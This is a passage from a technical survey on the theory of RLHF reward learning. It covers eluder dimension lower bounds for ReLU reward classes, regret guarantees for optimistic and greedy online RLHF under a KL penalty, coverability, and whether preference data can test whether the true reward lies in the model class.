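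The same paper shows how to confine the e^S factor to an early stage of learning. For errors with excess loss below 1/(12e^S), which is 0.0015 for S = 4, the logistic curve has almost the same slope under the candidate as under the truth. Counting only these errors, the dimension is proportional to d, up to a logarithm. Larger errors still contribute a term that grows as e^S, but apart from logarithms this term does not grow with the number of labels.

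### One unit with a flat region

All of these upper bounds require the link's slope to stay above zero. A ReLU unit computes max(0, z), which has slope zero for every negative z, so ρ is infinite and the bound is empty. Li and colleagues show that no better proof could rescue it. They consider rewards of the form

r(x) = max(0, θ·x + b),

where x is any vector of length at most 1 in d dimensions and ‖θ‖² + b² ≤ B². The eluder dimension is at least

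(B / 4ε)^(d/2).

The proof uses many well-separated directions and builds one unit for each. With B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the directions can be unit vectors at least 11.5 degrees apart, so that u·v ≤ 0.98 for any two of them. For each vector u, the unit 0.7 · max(0, u·x − 0.98) gives a reward of 0.014 at u and 0 at all the other vectors. If the true reward is 0 everywhere, a learner could label every vector but one and still be unable to rule out a reward of 0.014 at the last. This is the same problem as the search for one good response, with directions in place of responses. The bound also applies to the star number.

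The number of such directions grows exponentially with d. The table compares this lower bound with Osband and Van Roy's upper bound for linear rewards of the same size. (The packing estimate in the proof strictly gives an exponent of (d − 1)/2, but the figures shown here hold.)

| Dimension d | Linear reward, at most | One ReLU unit, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 280 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 560 | 9.8 × 10^6 |
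| 20 | 1,110 | 9.5 × 10^13 |
| 100 | 5,550 | 7.9 × 10^69 |

A unit with d = 20 has only 21 parameters. The logarithm of its covering number at a tolerance of 0.01 is at most about 120, so a modest number of random samples would be enough to fit it.

The surprises in this example are only 0.014, but they can be much larger in higher dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of a real transformer, a packing lemma that Bakhtiari and colleagues use guarantees at least e^128 (about 10^55) unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are all at most 0.5. For any one of these vectors u, the unit 0.89 · max(0, u·x − 0.5) still satisfies B = 1 and gives a reward of 0.445 at u and 0 at all the others. One unit with modest weights therefore allows as many surprises of 0.445 as there are vectors.

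### Hardness for every learner

A large eluder dimension can be harmless, as it is for the cut-off class, but Dong, Yang and Ma (2022) show in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* that it is not harmless for ReLU units. They also independently proved a similar lower bound. They study a learner that repeatedly picks a vector and observes its exact reward, and they prove that finding a near-optimal vector can take a number of tries exponential in d. Every reward is 0 until the learner tries a vector close to the right direction. If it has made fewer tries than half the number of separated directions, then for at least one possible right direction it will have seen only zeros with probability at least 1/2.

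Realizability holds throughout this example, and the labels have no noise. Comparisons would not help either, since two responses with zero reward are equally likely to win. So assuming that r* is in the class is not enough for a learner who has to find good responses, even when the class has few parameters.

Enlarging the class can also hurt when the true reward is simple. Optimistic algorithms choose the response with the highest reward that any remaining candidate gives it. Dong and colleagues apply one to the class

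r(x) = (1/64) θ₁·x + α max(0, θ₂·x − 31/32),

with α between 0 and 1, when the truth has α = 0 and is linear. The best true reward is 1/64. In any untested direction where the linear part is not negative, some candidate with α = 1 predicts at least 1/32, so the algorithm tries that direction next. Each try rules out such a bump only within a distance of 1/4, and exponentially many tries follow. On the linear class alone, the same algorithm would need a number that grows only polynomially with d.

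These results depend on ReLU's flat region. Dong and colleagues note that a single unit with a strictly increasing link and bounded derivatives allows learning in polynomially many steps. The problem returns in two-layer networks with leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope where ReLU is flat, because two leaky units can combine into one ordinary ReLU. They conjecture that deeper networks have the same problem with many other activation functions.

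### Rank and parity

Li and colleagues also compare the eluder dimension with a generalized rank, the smallest number of features that can express every function in the class as a generalized linear model. A ReLU unit has a rank of at most d + 1 if ReLU is allowed as the link function, but its eluder dimension is exponential in d.

The eluder dimension can also be much smaller than the number of features a generalized linear model needs. Suppose a response has d yes/no properties, and its reward is +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of "yes" answers within some subset of them is even or odd. There are 2^d such parity functions, one for each subset. Any generalized linear model with a non-decreasing link of bounded slope needs at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features to express them all, which is 1,023 for d = 20. Their eluder dimension is at most d, or 20 in this example, because parities are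 linear in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Each surprising input must be linearly independent of the earlier ones in that arithmetic, and at most d inputs can be.

A nonlinear reward class can therefore have a small eluder dimension if it has the right structure, and neither the number of parameters nor the rank is enough to determine that dimension. But nobody has identified such a structure in the functions that transformers compute.

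### What carries over to transformers

No published bound or estimate of the eluder dimension of a transformer reward class appears to exist. The closest measurement is in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026), which estimates that about 1,990 of the 2,304 directions in one layer of Gemma-2-2B affect the model's output on general text. This figure averages the effects of small changes to the layer, so a unit that is active on only a few texts would barely affect it, and it is not an estimate of the eluder dimension.

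The linear bound applies to a linear head on a frozen backbone. If feature vectors could be any point in the unit ball, the exponential lower bound would apply to a head with even one hidden ReLU unit, and to a fully trained transformer whose feed-forward layers can compute such units. But each feature vector has to come from an actual text, so not every point is possible.

The eluder dimension never exceeds the number of possible inputs, so it is at most 100,000 if the learner chooses from a fixed pool of 100,000 responses. This bound is weak because it allows every response in the pool to surprise the learner. It is useless for unrestricted text because the number of possible texts is enormous.

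The structure of real text could help more, depending on how close together the feature vectors lie. Many transformers normalise the last layer's output, which places all feature vectors on a sphere, or on a stretched sphere after a learned rescaling. A flat boundary can separate any point on such a surface from any finite set of other points, so a single ReLU unit with unrestricted weights can be positive on any one feature vector in a collection and zero on the others. The eluder dimension is therefore at least the number of distinct feature vectors.

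When the weights are bounded, the spacing of the feature vectors matters. Suppose the vectors have length 1 and the nearest other text has an inner product of 0.5 with the text in question. A unit with a weight norm B of 2.2 can then give that text a reward of 1 and all the others 0. If the inner product is 0.98, a norm of about 70 is enough, and if it is 0.999, about 1,400. Two paraphrases with almost identical features will therefore get similar rewards unless the weights are very large, while texts on unrelated subjects may be easy to isolate. For a frozen backbone with a one-unit head, researchers could measure a lower bound on the eluder dimension fairly simply, by embedding a large collection of responses and looking for the largest subset whose members are all at least a chosen angle apart.

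Low intrinsic dimension greatly improved the smoothness rates in the previous section, but it helps less here. If the feature vectors filled the unit ball of a 20-dimensional subspace, the bound for d = 20 would apply, and it exceeds 9 × 10^13. The eluder dimension would be manageable only if the vectors filled far fewer dimensions or only a small part of that ball. Zhang (2022), in *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, points out that regret bounds based on the eluder dimension become vacuous for ReLU networks when ε shrinks as one over the number of rounds.

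The lower bounds cover every setting of the weights, but training may exclude many of these functions. A short training run from pretrained weights, for example, may never produce a unit that responds to a single text. Proving this would require a description of the functions that training can reach, which current theory does not provide for transformers.

The distribution of inputs can also make the problem easier. Developers usually draw prompts from a fixed source, even when the learner chooses the responses. The disagreement coefficient accounts for such a distribution by measuring how often functions that are close to r* on average still differ noticeably from it on a random input. For cut-offs on evenly distributed inputs, it is at most about 2, although the eluder dimension is n. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) notes that the coefficient can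 be much smaller than the eluder dimension because it depends on the distribution. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives upper bounds on it in terms of the eluder dimension and the square of the star number. The coefficient is less useful for responses, because RLHF changes their distribution.

### Linearized networks and information gain

The previous section approximated very wide networks by linearizing them. A linearized network has one feature per weight, so the linear bound is at least the number of weights, which is in the billions for a large model. A finer measure, the information gain, counts only the directions in which the features vary substantially.

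Suppose the weight changes have independent normal prior distributions with variance 1, and the labels have normal noise with variance λ. The information gain is the reduction in uncertainty about the reward, measured by entropy, after T labels:

½ [ log(1 + s₁²/λ) + … + log(1 + s_T²/λ) ],

where s_t² is the variance that remains in the reward of the t-th input just before the learner sees its label. A surprising input has a large s_t and adds a lot to the sum, so a limit on the sum also limits the number of surprises. Li and colleagues cite a result by Huang and colleagues that makes this exact enough to call the two measures equivalent for classes of this linear but possibly infinite-dimensional kind.

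The information gain also equals ½ Σ log(1 + μ_j/λ), where the μ_j are the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the inputs' features. It is therefore closely related to the effective dimension in the previous section. In the two examples there, the information gain is about 490 when the effective dimension is about 500, and about 34,700 when the effective dimension is about 50,000.

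For a learner that chooses its own inputs, the relevant quantity is the maximum information gain, which is the largest information gain over all sets of T inputs the learner might pick. The eigenvalues of existing data are not enough to determine it, because existing responses may vary in only a few directions while the network's features still allow many others, and a policy searching for high rewards could move in those directions.

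Linearization does not remove the hard cases. Dong and colleagues discuss NeuralUCB, an optimistic algorithm for linearized networks whose guarantee depends on an effective dimension. Since no algorithm can solve their ReLU problems in polynomially many steps, they conclude that the effective dimension must be exponential on those problems. But the guarantee also depends on how much the weights must change to represent the reward, so that quantity could be the exponential one instead. Either way, a linearized class with a small information gain and a moderate bound on its weight changes cannot contain all of these isolated bumps. Assuming that r* lies in such a class therefore restricts which preferences people can have, because it excludes some rewards that are high only in a small region and flat everywhere else.

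## Do guarantees for online RLHF need a small eluder dimension?

In each round of online RLHF, the current policy answers a new prompt, and an annotator either scores the answer or compares it with a second one. The learner then refits the reward model to all labels so far and computes the next policy from it. The KL penalty always measures divergence from the original reference policy π_ref. Theorists usually measure performance by cumulative regret, the sum over T rounds of how far each policy falls short of the best one in true reward minus KL penalty. They write the penalty's weight as 1/η, so η is 1/β in the earlier notation, and a large η means a weak penalty.

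A learner that relies only on its fitted reward may rarely try a good response that the reward model scores too low. The classical remedy is optimism, which here means giving a bonus to any response whose reward is still uncertain. The eluder dimension appears in the guarantees because of these bonuses.

### The sum of the bonuses

The sharpest result of this kind comes from Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner observes noisy numerical rewards, and r* lies between 0 and 1 and belongs to a finite class R. They measure the uncertainty about a response y to a prompt x by

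U(x, y) = max over r₁, r₂ in R of |r₁(x, y) − r₂(x, y)| / √( λ + Σ ( r₁(x_i, y_i) − r₂(x_i, y_i) )² ),

where the sum runs over past rounds and λ is a positive constant. U is large when two candidate rewards nearly agree on everything seen so far but disagree about y. The bonus is b = min(1, cU), with c² equal to 16 log(|R|T/δ). (The theorem gives this as the value of c, but the stated bound requires it to be c².) The next policy is proportional to π_ref · exp( η(r̂ + b) ).

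With high probability, r̂ + b is at least r* for every response. The regret in one round is then at most 4η times the expected squared bonus. The square comes from the KL penalty, which makes the policy change smoothly with the reward, so that halving a small error in the reward cuts the regret to about a quarter. Earlier proofs discarded this effect and added up the bonuses themselves, which gives a regret of order √T. The squared bonuses add up to at most about c² times

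d_E = the largest possible value of Σ min( 1, U(x_t, y_t)² )

over all sequences of T inputs. This is a version of the eluder dimension that weights each surprise by its size. The regret is therefore of order

η · d_E · log( |R|T/δ ),

which grows only logarithmically with T if d_E does.

For a linear head with 4,096 features, rewards in an interval of length 1 and λ = 1, d_E is at most about 45,000 after a million rounds. Replacing |R| with the covering number from the section on data makes the logarithm about 28,000. With η = 1 and the constant left out, the regret bound is 1.3 billion, but the regret is at most 2 per round, or 2 million in total. The bound becomes informative only after more than a billion rounds.

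With one hidden ReLU unit, the bound may never become informative. The previous section described at least 10^55 rewards in 4,096 dimensions, each equal to 0.445 at a different vector in a list and 0 at all the others. If responses can have these feature vectors, each new one has U² of at least 0.445², or about 0.2, because the reward that equals 0.445 there agrees with the zero function on all the earlier ones. So d_E is at least 0.2T for any feasible T. For η of 1 or more, the bound then exceeds the trivial 2T once the logarithm exceeds 10, which it does for any neural class of realistic size.

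The bonus is also hard to compute, because finding U for one response means searching for two reward models that give the same rewards on all past data and differ as much as possible on that response.

### Sampling without a bonus

In their paper on greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues remove the bonus and compute each policy directly from the fitted reward. The policy still samples at random, so "greedy" does not mean always giving the top-scoring answer. In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other from π_ref.

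This works because the KL penalty forces some exploration. For a reward between 0 and 1,

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) = exp( η r(x, y) ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(ηr) under π_ref. The numerator and Z(x) both lie between 1 and e^η, so the ratio lies between e^(−η) and e^η. However wrong the fitted reward is, the learner keeps trying every response that π_ref would give, at a rate at most e^η times lower.

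The regret bound of Wu and colleagues still contains d_E, multiplied by e^η and log(|R|T/δ). It requires the finite, realizable class of rewards or preference functions described in the first section. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, traced the dependence on η through the proofs and found larger factors than e^η: ηe^(2η) for Bradley–Terry and ηe^(3η) + η³e^(9η) for general preferences. The factor for general preferences is about 8,100 at η = 1 and more than 10^42 at η = 10.

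Wang and colleagues then removed the eluder dimension from the bound altogether. Their argument is short in the case of numerical rewards:

1. The regret in round t is at most η times S_t, the expected squared error of r̂ under a policy "between" the learned one and the best one. This policy comes from a weighted average of r̂ and r*.
2. Since r* is in the class, least squares fits it well on past policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected squared errors of r̂ under the t − 1 past policies add up to at most 72 log(2|R|T³/δ).
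3. Any two policies of this form give a response probabilities that differ by a factor of at most e^(2η). So S_t is at most e^(2η) times the error under any past policy, and hence at most e^(2η) times the average, which is 72 log(2|R|T³/δ)/(t − 1).
4. Adding 1/(t − 1) over the rounds gives at most 1 + log T.

The regret is therefore of order ηe^(2η) · log T · log(|R|T/δ). The bound has the same form for Bradley–Terry comparisons, and for general preferences e^(3η) replaces e^(2η). The worst-case order of inputs no longer matters because each round's inputs come from policies that overlap with all earlier ones, so a small average error in past rounds implies a small average error in the next round.

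The bound still depends on the size of the reward class through log|R|. For numerical rewards and η = 1, it becomes informative after about 300 million rounds for the linear head, and after about 1.7 × 10^15 rounds if |R| is the number of possible weight settings of an 8-billion-parameter model.

Ignoring constants, greedy sampling has the better bound when e^(2η) log T is smaller than d_E. For the linear head at a million rounds, that means η below about 4. Wang and colleagues tested the trade-off on a toy problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate rewards, running 5,000 rounds at values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate η, but optimism did better at large η, where the greedy policy could settle on a poor response. With only five candidates, the experiment doesn't test rich classes, but it confirms that greedy sampling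 depends on the penalty.

### Rare good responses and the regularised objective

These results are compatible with the theorem of Dong and colleagues that finding a good response can take any learner exponentially many tries, because the KL penalty changes what counts as success. Suppose again that one of a million responses has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, and that π_ref chooses among them uniformly. The table shows how often the best regularised policy gives the good response, and how much regret a learner accumulates if it stays at π_ref for a million rounds.

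| η | Share of the best policy's answers | Regret over a million rounds at π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00027% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 2.2% | 2,180 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 309,000 |

At η = 1, the good response is as hard to find as before, but a learner that misses it does almost as well as the best policy, because even that policy hardly ever gives it. At η = 20, the best policy gives it almost every time, so the learner has to find it to do well. The greedy bound reflects this difference in its factor e^(2η), which is 7.4 at η = 1 and 2.4 × 10^17 at η = 20.

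So the guarantee avoids the eluder dimension partly by bounding only the regularised regret, which is a weaker goal. That is reasonable if developers want a policy close to π_ref for its own sake. But developers commonly use the penalty mainly to protect against errors in the reward model, and in that case a policy with low regularised regret may still earn much less reward than is achievable.

### How large the density ratio can be

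Kang (2026) notes in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that, for rewards between −B and B, the same calculation gives a ratio to π_ref of at most e^(2ηB). At η = 10 and B = 1, this bound is e^20, or about 4.9 × 10^8.

A policy can come close to this limit. Suppose π_ref opens an answer with a certain odd phrase once in 485 million samples, and the reward is 1 for such answers and −1 for all others. At η = 10, the best regularised policy opens half of its answers with the phrase. A learner that starts from π_ref and has no other reason to try the phrase would need hundreds of millions of samples to see it once, so some dependence on the ratio is unavoidable for such a learner.

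The proof by Wang and colleagues compares two learned policies, each of which can differ from π_ref by this factor. For rewards between −1 and 1, their e^(2η) therefore becomes e^(4η), which is 2.4 × 10^17 at η = 10. Rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 does not help, because η must then double to keep the policy the same. A guarantee with this factor is meaningful for η around 1 but not for η = 10, which corresponds to β = 0.1 in the earlier example about answers in Portuguese.

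### Regret of the top-ranked response

Kang measures a different quantity, the true reward lost by giving the response that the fitted reward ranks first. In this "temperature-zero" sense, the total regret of greedy online RLHF stays below a constant however long it runs. The theorem requires realizability, exact optimisation and a compact class of continuous rewards. It also requires that, under every reward in the class and for almost every prompt, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin Δ.

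For pairwise comparisons, the constant contains e^(8ηB), where B bounds the rewards after they are centred to average zero under π_ref. With B = 1, the constant is at least 380,000 times the largest possible loss in one round at η = 1, and more than 10^36 times that loss at η = 10. The corresponding offline theorem, for comparisons drawn from π_ref, does not need the density ratio, and its regret bound falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

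The margin is a more serious obstacle for neural networks. If two rewards differ by less than Δ/2 everywhere and one of them has a margin of Δ, they have the same best response. Now change the weights of a network gradually from one setting to another. If every reward along the way has the margin, the best response can't change, so it is the same at both settings for almost every prompt. A class that contains every network with weights within some bounds therefore either violates the assumption or leaves nothing to learn about the best response. The theorem is nontrivial only for classes with gaps between their members, such as finite ones. Rounding weights to 16 bits makes the class finite, but the margin may then be tiny, which makes the constant even larger.

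Kang's simulation has six responses and a reward with 25 weights. For η of 1, 2 and 3, the temperature-zero regret per round fell almost to zero well before round 100. The true reward had a margin of 0.27, but the fitted class included a reward that scores everything equally, so the class did not satisfy the theorem's assumption. Learning which response is best may therefore be fast under weaker conditions than the proof requires, at least in small problems.

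### Coverage of features

Another way to avoid the exponential factor is to assume that exploration covers the feature space. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models the probability that one response beats another as σ(φ₁ · Θφ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are the responses' known feature vectors and Θ is an unknown matrix that changes sign when transposed. This model allows preference cycles. In each round, the greedy policy supplies one response and a fixed exploration policy supplies the other. The feature vectors of the exploration policy's responses must have an average squared component of at least C_min > 0 in every direction.

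Their regret bound is of order ηd⁴(log T)²/C_min, divided by the smallest slope of σ. It has no factor exponential in η, and it holds for any strongly convex penalty, not just KL. A second bound, of order √T, does not depend on η and is smaller when the penalty is weak. But C_min cannot exceed 1/d, so the first bound grows at least as d⁵, which is about 10^18 for 4,096 features. The first bound also relies on a fixed feature map and a specific formula for preferences, so it is of little use for a fully trained transformer.

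Changing the penalty alone does not remove the eluder dimension from the optimistic bound. Wu and colleagues replace KL with a broad family of f-divergence penalties and again obtain logarithmic regret, but their bound still contains d_E and assumes a finite, realizable class.

### Coverability

The density ratio limits how far policies can be from π_ref, but π_ref may not be the best source of data for comparing them. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced coverability, which asks how well any single distribution could cover all the policies under consideration. For a set of policies Π and one response per prompt,

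C_cov(Π) = min over μ of the largest value of π(y | x) / μ(y | x),

where the largest value is over all policies π in Π, prompts x and responses y. The learner does not need to know the best μ. It only has to exist.

For each prompt, the best μ makes every response's probability proportional to the highest probability any policy in Π gives it. C_cov is the sum of these highest probabilities for the prompt where that sum is largest. In the example with a million responses, suppose any one of them could be the good one. The sum is 2.7 at η = 1, about 21,600 at η = 10 and about 998,000 at η = 20. It is close to e^η while the penalty is strong and levels off at the number of responses when the penalty is weak.

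*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) uses this measure for an online algorithm called XPO, which trains the policy directly on preferences and explores deliberately. To come within ε of the best regularised policy, it needs on the order of

C_cov(Π) · log|Π| / ε²

rounds, up to logarithms. Because the bound depends on C_cov and not on how well π_ref covers good responses, XPO can benefit from exploring responses that π_ref rarely gives. The price is a dependence on 1/ε², whereas the logarithmic regret bounds correspond to roughly 1/ε.

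Coverability depends on the reward class only through the policies it produces. For any reward class with values between −B and B, it is at most e^(2ηB), because π_ref can serve as μ. This bound makes coverability better suited to neural networks than the eluder dimension. However, it doesn't account for what a label on one response reveals about others. Suppose a million responses have feature vectors spaced evenly around a circle, the reward is linear in these two features, and each policy always gives the top-scoring response. Every response is the best for some weights, so C_cov is a million. The eluder dimension at ε = 0.01 is at most about 110, since a few labels determine both weights.

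Other measures replace the worst-case ratio with an average. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) defines the coverage of a policy π′ by a policy π as the average of π′(y | x)/π(y | x) over responses drawn from π′. In the million-response example at η = 10, the coverage of the best policy by π_ref is 465, while the largest ratio is about 21,600. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* develops another alternative, L₁-coverage, which a learner can optimise to explore.

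Coverage can also improve during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that each update makes the policy cover the target better, provided that each batch of comparisons is large enough. The next batch is then more informative. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and policies that are linear in known features before normalisation.

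### What the offline guarantees already had

Guarantees for a fixed dataset have never used the eluder dimension, because the learner does not choose new inputs. In Wu and colleagues' offline theorem for Bradley–Terry, the number of comparisons is proportional to ηe^(2η) · C · log(|R|/δ)/ε, where C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from π_ref.

The proof of Wang and colleagues in effect applies an offline guarantee of this kind in every round. For numerical rewards, a learner that collected all its data from π_ref would get a slightly better bound on the policies it computes, because Step 3 would then compare each policy with π_ref, and e^η would replace e^(2η). The theorem shows that greedy online learning is safe when the penalty is strong, but not that online learning is preferable to collecting all the data in advance. Results that do show an advantage, such as those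 for XPO and for improving coverage, rely on other arguments.

All of these online results still assume that the truth lies in the learner's class:

| Result | What measures the difficulty of exploring | What the class must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | eluder dimension | r*, in a finite class |
| Wu and colleagues, greedy sampling | eluder dimension, times e^(2η) for Bradley–Terry or e^(3η) + η²e^(9η) for general preferences | r* or the true preference function, in a finite class |
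| Wang and colleagues | e^(2η), or e^(3η) for general preferences | r* or the true preference function, in a finite class |
| Kang | e^(8ηB) | r*, in a compact class with a uniform margin |
| Lee and colleagues | 1/C_min and the number of features | the true matrix Θ, for known features |
| *Exploratory Preference Optimization* | coverability | the best regularised policy |

XPO's assumption about policies is the same as weak realizability if Π consists of the policies that a reward class produces.

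Replacing |R| with a covering number allows the class to be infinite, but it does not allow r* to lie at a fixed distance from the class. If r* does, step 2 in the proof of Wang and colleagues fails for the same reason as the likelihood argument in the first section. The total error on past policies can then grow in proportion to t, so dividing by t − 1 no longer makes S_t shrink, and the regret bound has a term that grows linearly with T. Hong and colleagues analyse this case for online learning with a KL penalty.

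## Can preference data show whether the assumption holds?

The guarantees weaken if the true reward r* lies outside the reward class, so developers have good reason to check whether it does. For some classes, preference data can refute realizability by showing that r* is outside the class, and can also give a fair estimate of the approximation error. The theorems assume that this error is zero, but no finite sample can certify that unless the class contains every possible reward, in which case realizability holds regardless of the data.

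### Held-out loss and the noise floor

One check is to score the reward model on comparisons kept out of training. Let the label be 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise, and let q be the model's predicted probability that the first response wins. The Brier loss is the squared difference between the label and q, so always predicting 1/2 gives a loss of 0.25. If the reward model's loss is 0.23, the model may have every probability right while annotators disagree a lot, or a much better predictor may exist. To tell which, we need the noise floor, which is the loss of a predictor that knows every true preference probability p. For the Brier loss, the noise floor is the average of p(1 − p).

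If each pair of responses gets only one label, we cannot determine this floor from the data alone. Annotators might choose the first response with exactly the model's probability q, in which case the whole loss of 0.23 is noise. Or they might all agree on every pair, with the winner varying from pair to pair as if fixed in advance by a coin toss that picks the first response with probability q. In that case, the whole loss is the model's error. Single labels on distinct pairs look the same in both cases.

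The same difficulty affects agnostic learning, which drops realizability and requires only a predictor whose error is within ε of the lowest in the class. In *Testably Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions*, Slot, Tiegel and Wiedmer (2024) point out that held-out data cannot confirm this guarantee when labels are noisy, because they give an estimate of the predictor's error but the lowest error in the class is unknown. They study a remedy called testable learning, which first runs a test on the inputs. Whenever the test accepts, the learner's error must be within ε of the lowest in the class. The test must accept inputs that follow a given distribution, usually a Gaussian, and it compares averages of products of features with their Gaussian values. With 4,096 features, there are about 12 trillion such products up to degree four. The test also checks only the distribution of the inputs,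 so it cannot show whether r* is in the class.

Learning is possible without first checking whether the assumption holds. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, show how to turn any learner that assumes realizability into an agnostic one. Their method runs the original learner on every labelling the class can produce for an unlabelled sample, then keeps the result that best fits a second, labelled sample. A rich class can label 1,000 comparisons in 2^1000 ways, so the result establishes how much data is enough but does not provide a practical procedure.

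One label per comparison is enough to estimate the noise if preferences vary smoothly, because similar comparisons then serve as repeats of each other. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) uses this idea to estimate the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier. The mean squared error of the estimate falls as N^(−2γ/(γ+d)), where N is the sample size, d the dimension and γ a measure of smoothness. With γ = 1, halving the typical error takes 2^11 = 2,048 times as much data when d = 10 and 2^4097 times as much when d = 4,096.

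### Responses that the data never include

Suppose two possible true rewards agree on every response the data source produces but differ by 10 on responses that open with an odd phrase the source never uses. They produce identical data, yet one may be in the class and the other outside it. For this reason, Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, restrict their test of preference models to the pairs that annotators compared.

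This matters because some learners need a limit on the worst-case error. *Dealing With Misspecification In Fixed-Confidence Linear Top-m Identification* (2021) considers a learner that looks for the best few of many options. Each option's reward is a linear function of known features plus a deviation. Without an upper limit on the largest deviation, the learner is no better off than if it knew nothing about the rewards' structure. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a related problem. It also shows that a learner that knows a limit L can widen its margin of error by L√d, where d is the number of features, and otherwise proceed as before. With 4,096 features and L = 0.01, the extra margin is 0.64, which is large for rewards between 0 and 1. Preference data cannot supply L, because L also covers responses that the data never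 include.

### Why no sample can certify zero error

Even among the kinds of comparison the data cover, a violation can be too rare to appear in the sample. Balcan and Haghtalab (2020), in *Noise in Classification*, note that a classifier in the class may fit every example in a sample even when the class contains no perfect classifier. Suppose the reward class is wrong about one comparison in a million. A sample of 100,000 comparisons then has a 90% chance of containing no such case. If a developer could recognise every violation and saw none in 100,000 comparisons, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000. More data would lower this limit but never bring it to zero.

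Donoho (1988) describes the general pattern in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*. One of his examples is the number of modes, or peaks, of an unknown probability density. A statistician can sometimes conclude with 95% confidence that a density has at least three peaks, but never that it has at most three, because a fourth peak could be too small to show up in the sample. Donoho's lower bound is the smallest number of peaks among all distributions compatible with the data at the chosen confidence level.

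The same procedure works for misspecification. We take all the preference probabilities compatible with the data and find the smallest distance from any of them to the reward class. If that distance is positive, realizability is false, and the distance is a lower limit on the error. If it is zero, realizability may still be false, since some reward just outside the class fits the data equally well. With suitable data we can also set an upper limit on the error over the sampled comparisons. A small upper limit may be enough for a developer, but it doesn't establish that r* is exactly in the class, as some theorems require.

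Devroye and Lugosi (2002) point out that a property can be untestable under one definition but testable under a weaker one. They show that having a single peak is "discernible", meaning that some rule for guessing whether the property holds makes only finitely many mistakes as data accumulate. For a reward class of limited size, a developer could similarly declare r* to be in the class whenever the estimated distance falls below a slowly shrinking threshold. The declarations would eventually be right and stay right, but the developer would never know when this had happened.

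### Classes that can fit any sample

Realizability is easiest to refute when the class is small. In *Are all models wrong?*, Müller, Luo and Barber (2025) ask when data can show that every member of a class has a positive expected loss, without assumptions about where the data come from. If no member fits the sample perfectly, then with 95% confidence the lowest expected loss is at least 0.05 times the lowest training loss, so a lowest training loss of 0.2 gives a lower limit of 0.01. The proof needs only that the lowest training loss is, on average, no higher than the lowest expected loss. They also give a tighter limit for bounded losses.

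The picture changes if the class can fit far more data than anyone has collected. Suppose it can fit any N data points perfectly, and we have n. Then any valid 95% lower limit is above zero with probability at most

0.05 + n²/(2N).

Suppose we draw N points from the true source and build a second source that samples uniformly from those points. Some member of the class has zero loss on the second source, so a valid method must report zero there at least 95% of the time. A sample of n points from the second source is indistinguishable from one from the true source unless it includes one of the N points twice, which happens with probability at most n²/(2N).

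In this theorem, zero loss means predicting every label correctly. Noisy preferences make that impossible even when r* is in the class, so a positive lower limit on the loss would not refute realizability. The argument for the negative result still applies to noisy preferences. Suppose true preference probabilities lie between 2% and 98%, and the class can assign either extreme to each of N comparisons, in any combination. For each comparison, replace the true probability with 2% or 98%, chosen at random so that the average equals the true probability. Realizability then holds, but a sample of n single labels has the same distribution as before unless a comparison repeats. So a test with a 5% false-alarm rate rejects realizability with probability at most 5% + n²/(2N), however far r* is from the class.

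An earlier estimate put the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model at about 25 billion yes/no labels. If the model can fit any labels on that many comparisons, a test with 10,000 comparisons rejects realizability with probability at most 5.2%, barely more often than a test that ignores the data. With 100,000 comparisons the limit is 25%, so the test would usually miss even a gross violation.

Between n and n², whether the data can refute a class depends on the class. Müller and colleagues consider functions that take at most m different values, such as regression trees with m leaves. A sample of 1,000 data points can refute such a class for m up to about 135,000, even though the class fits the sample perfectly. If a function in the class had generated the labels, some of them would almost certainly coincide, so a sample without repeated labels is evidence against the class. This test does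 not help with preferences, because their labels have only two values.

Linear functions behave differently. When the features are Gaussian and far outnumber the data points, no valid lower limit is useful. With 4,096 features and 100 numerical labels, Müller and colleagues bound the chance of a positive limit at 13%. Once the data points outnumber the features, the simple method based on training loss usually works.

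### Finding the best fit can be intractable

To refute a small enough class, we need the lowest loss that any member achieves, but a training run gives the loss of only one member. This is a minor problem for a linear head, because the usual log loss is convex and standard methods find its minimum. A linear program can also determine whether some head orders every comparison in the sample correctly. If every head gets at least a few comparisons wrong, finding the fewest errors any head can make is much harder. Balcan and Haghtalab cite a proof that finding a linear classifier noticeably better than chance is NP-hard in the worst case, even when a nearly perfect one exists.

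Even deciding whether a neural network of a given size can fit a dataset exactly is hard. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two outputs, this is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial with integer coefficients and many variables has a real root. Researchers widely believe that problem is harder than NP-complete ones. The result holds even with only two inputs and 13 different labels. Some datasets with whole-number entries can be fit exactly only with irrational weights.

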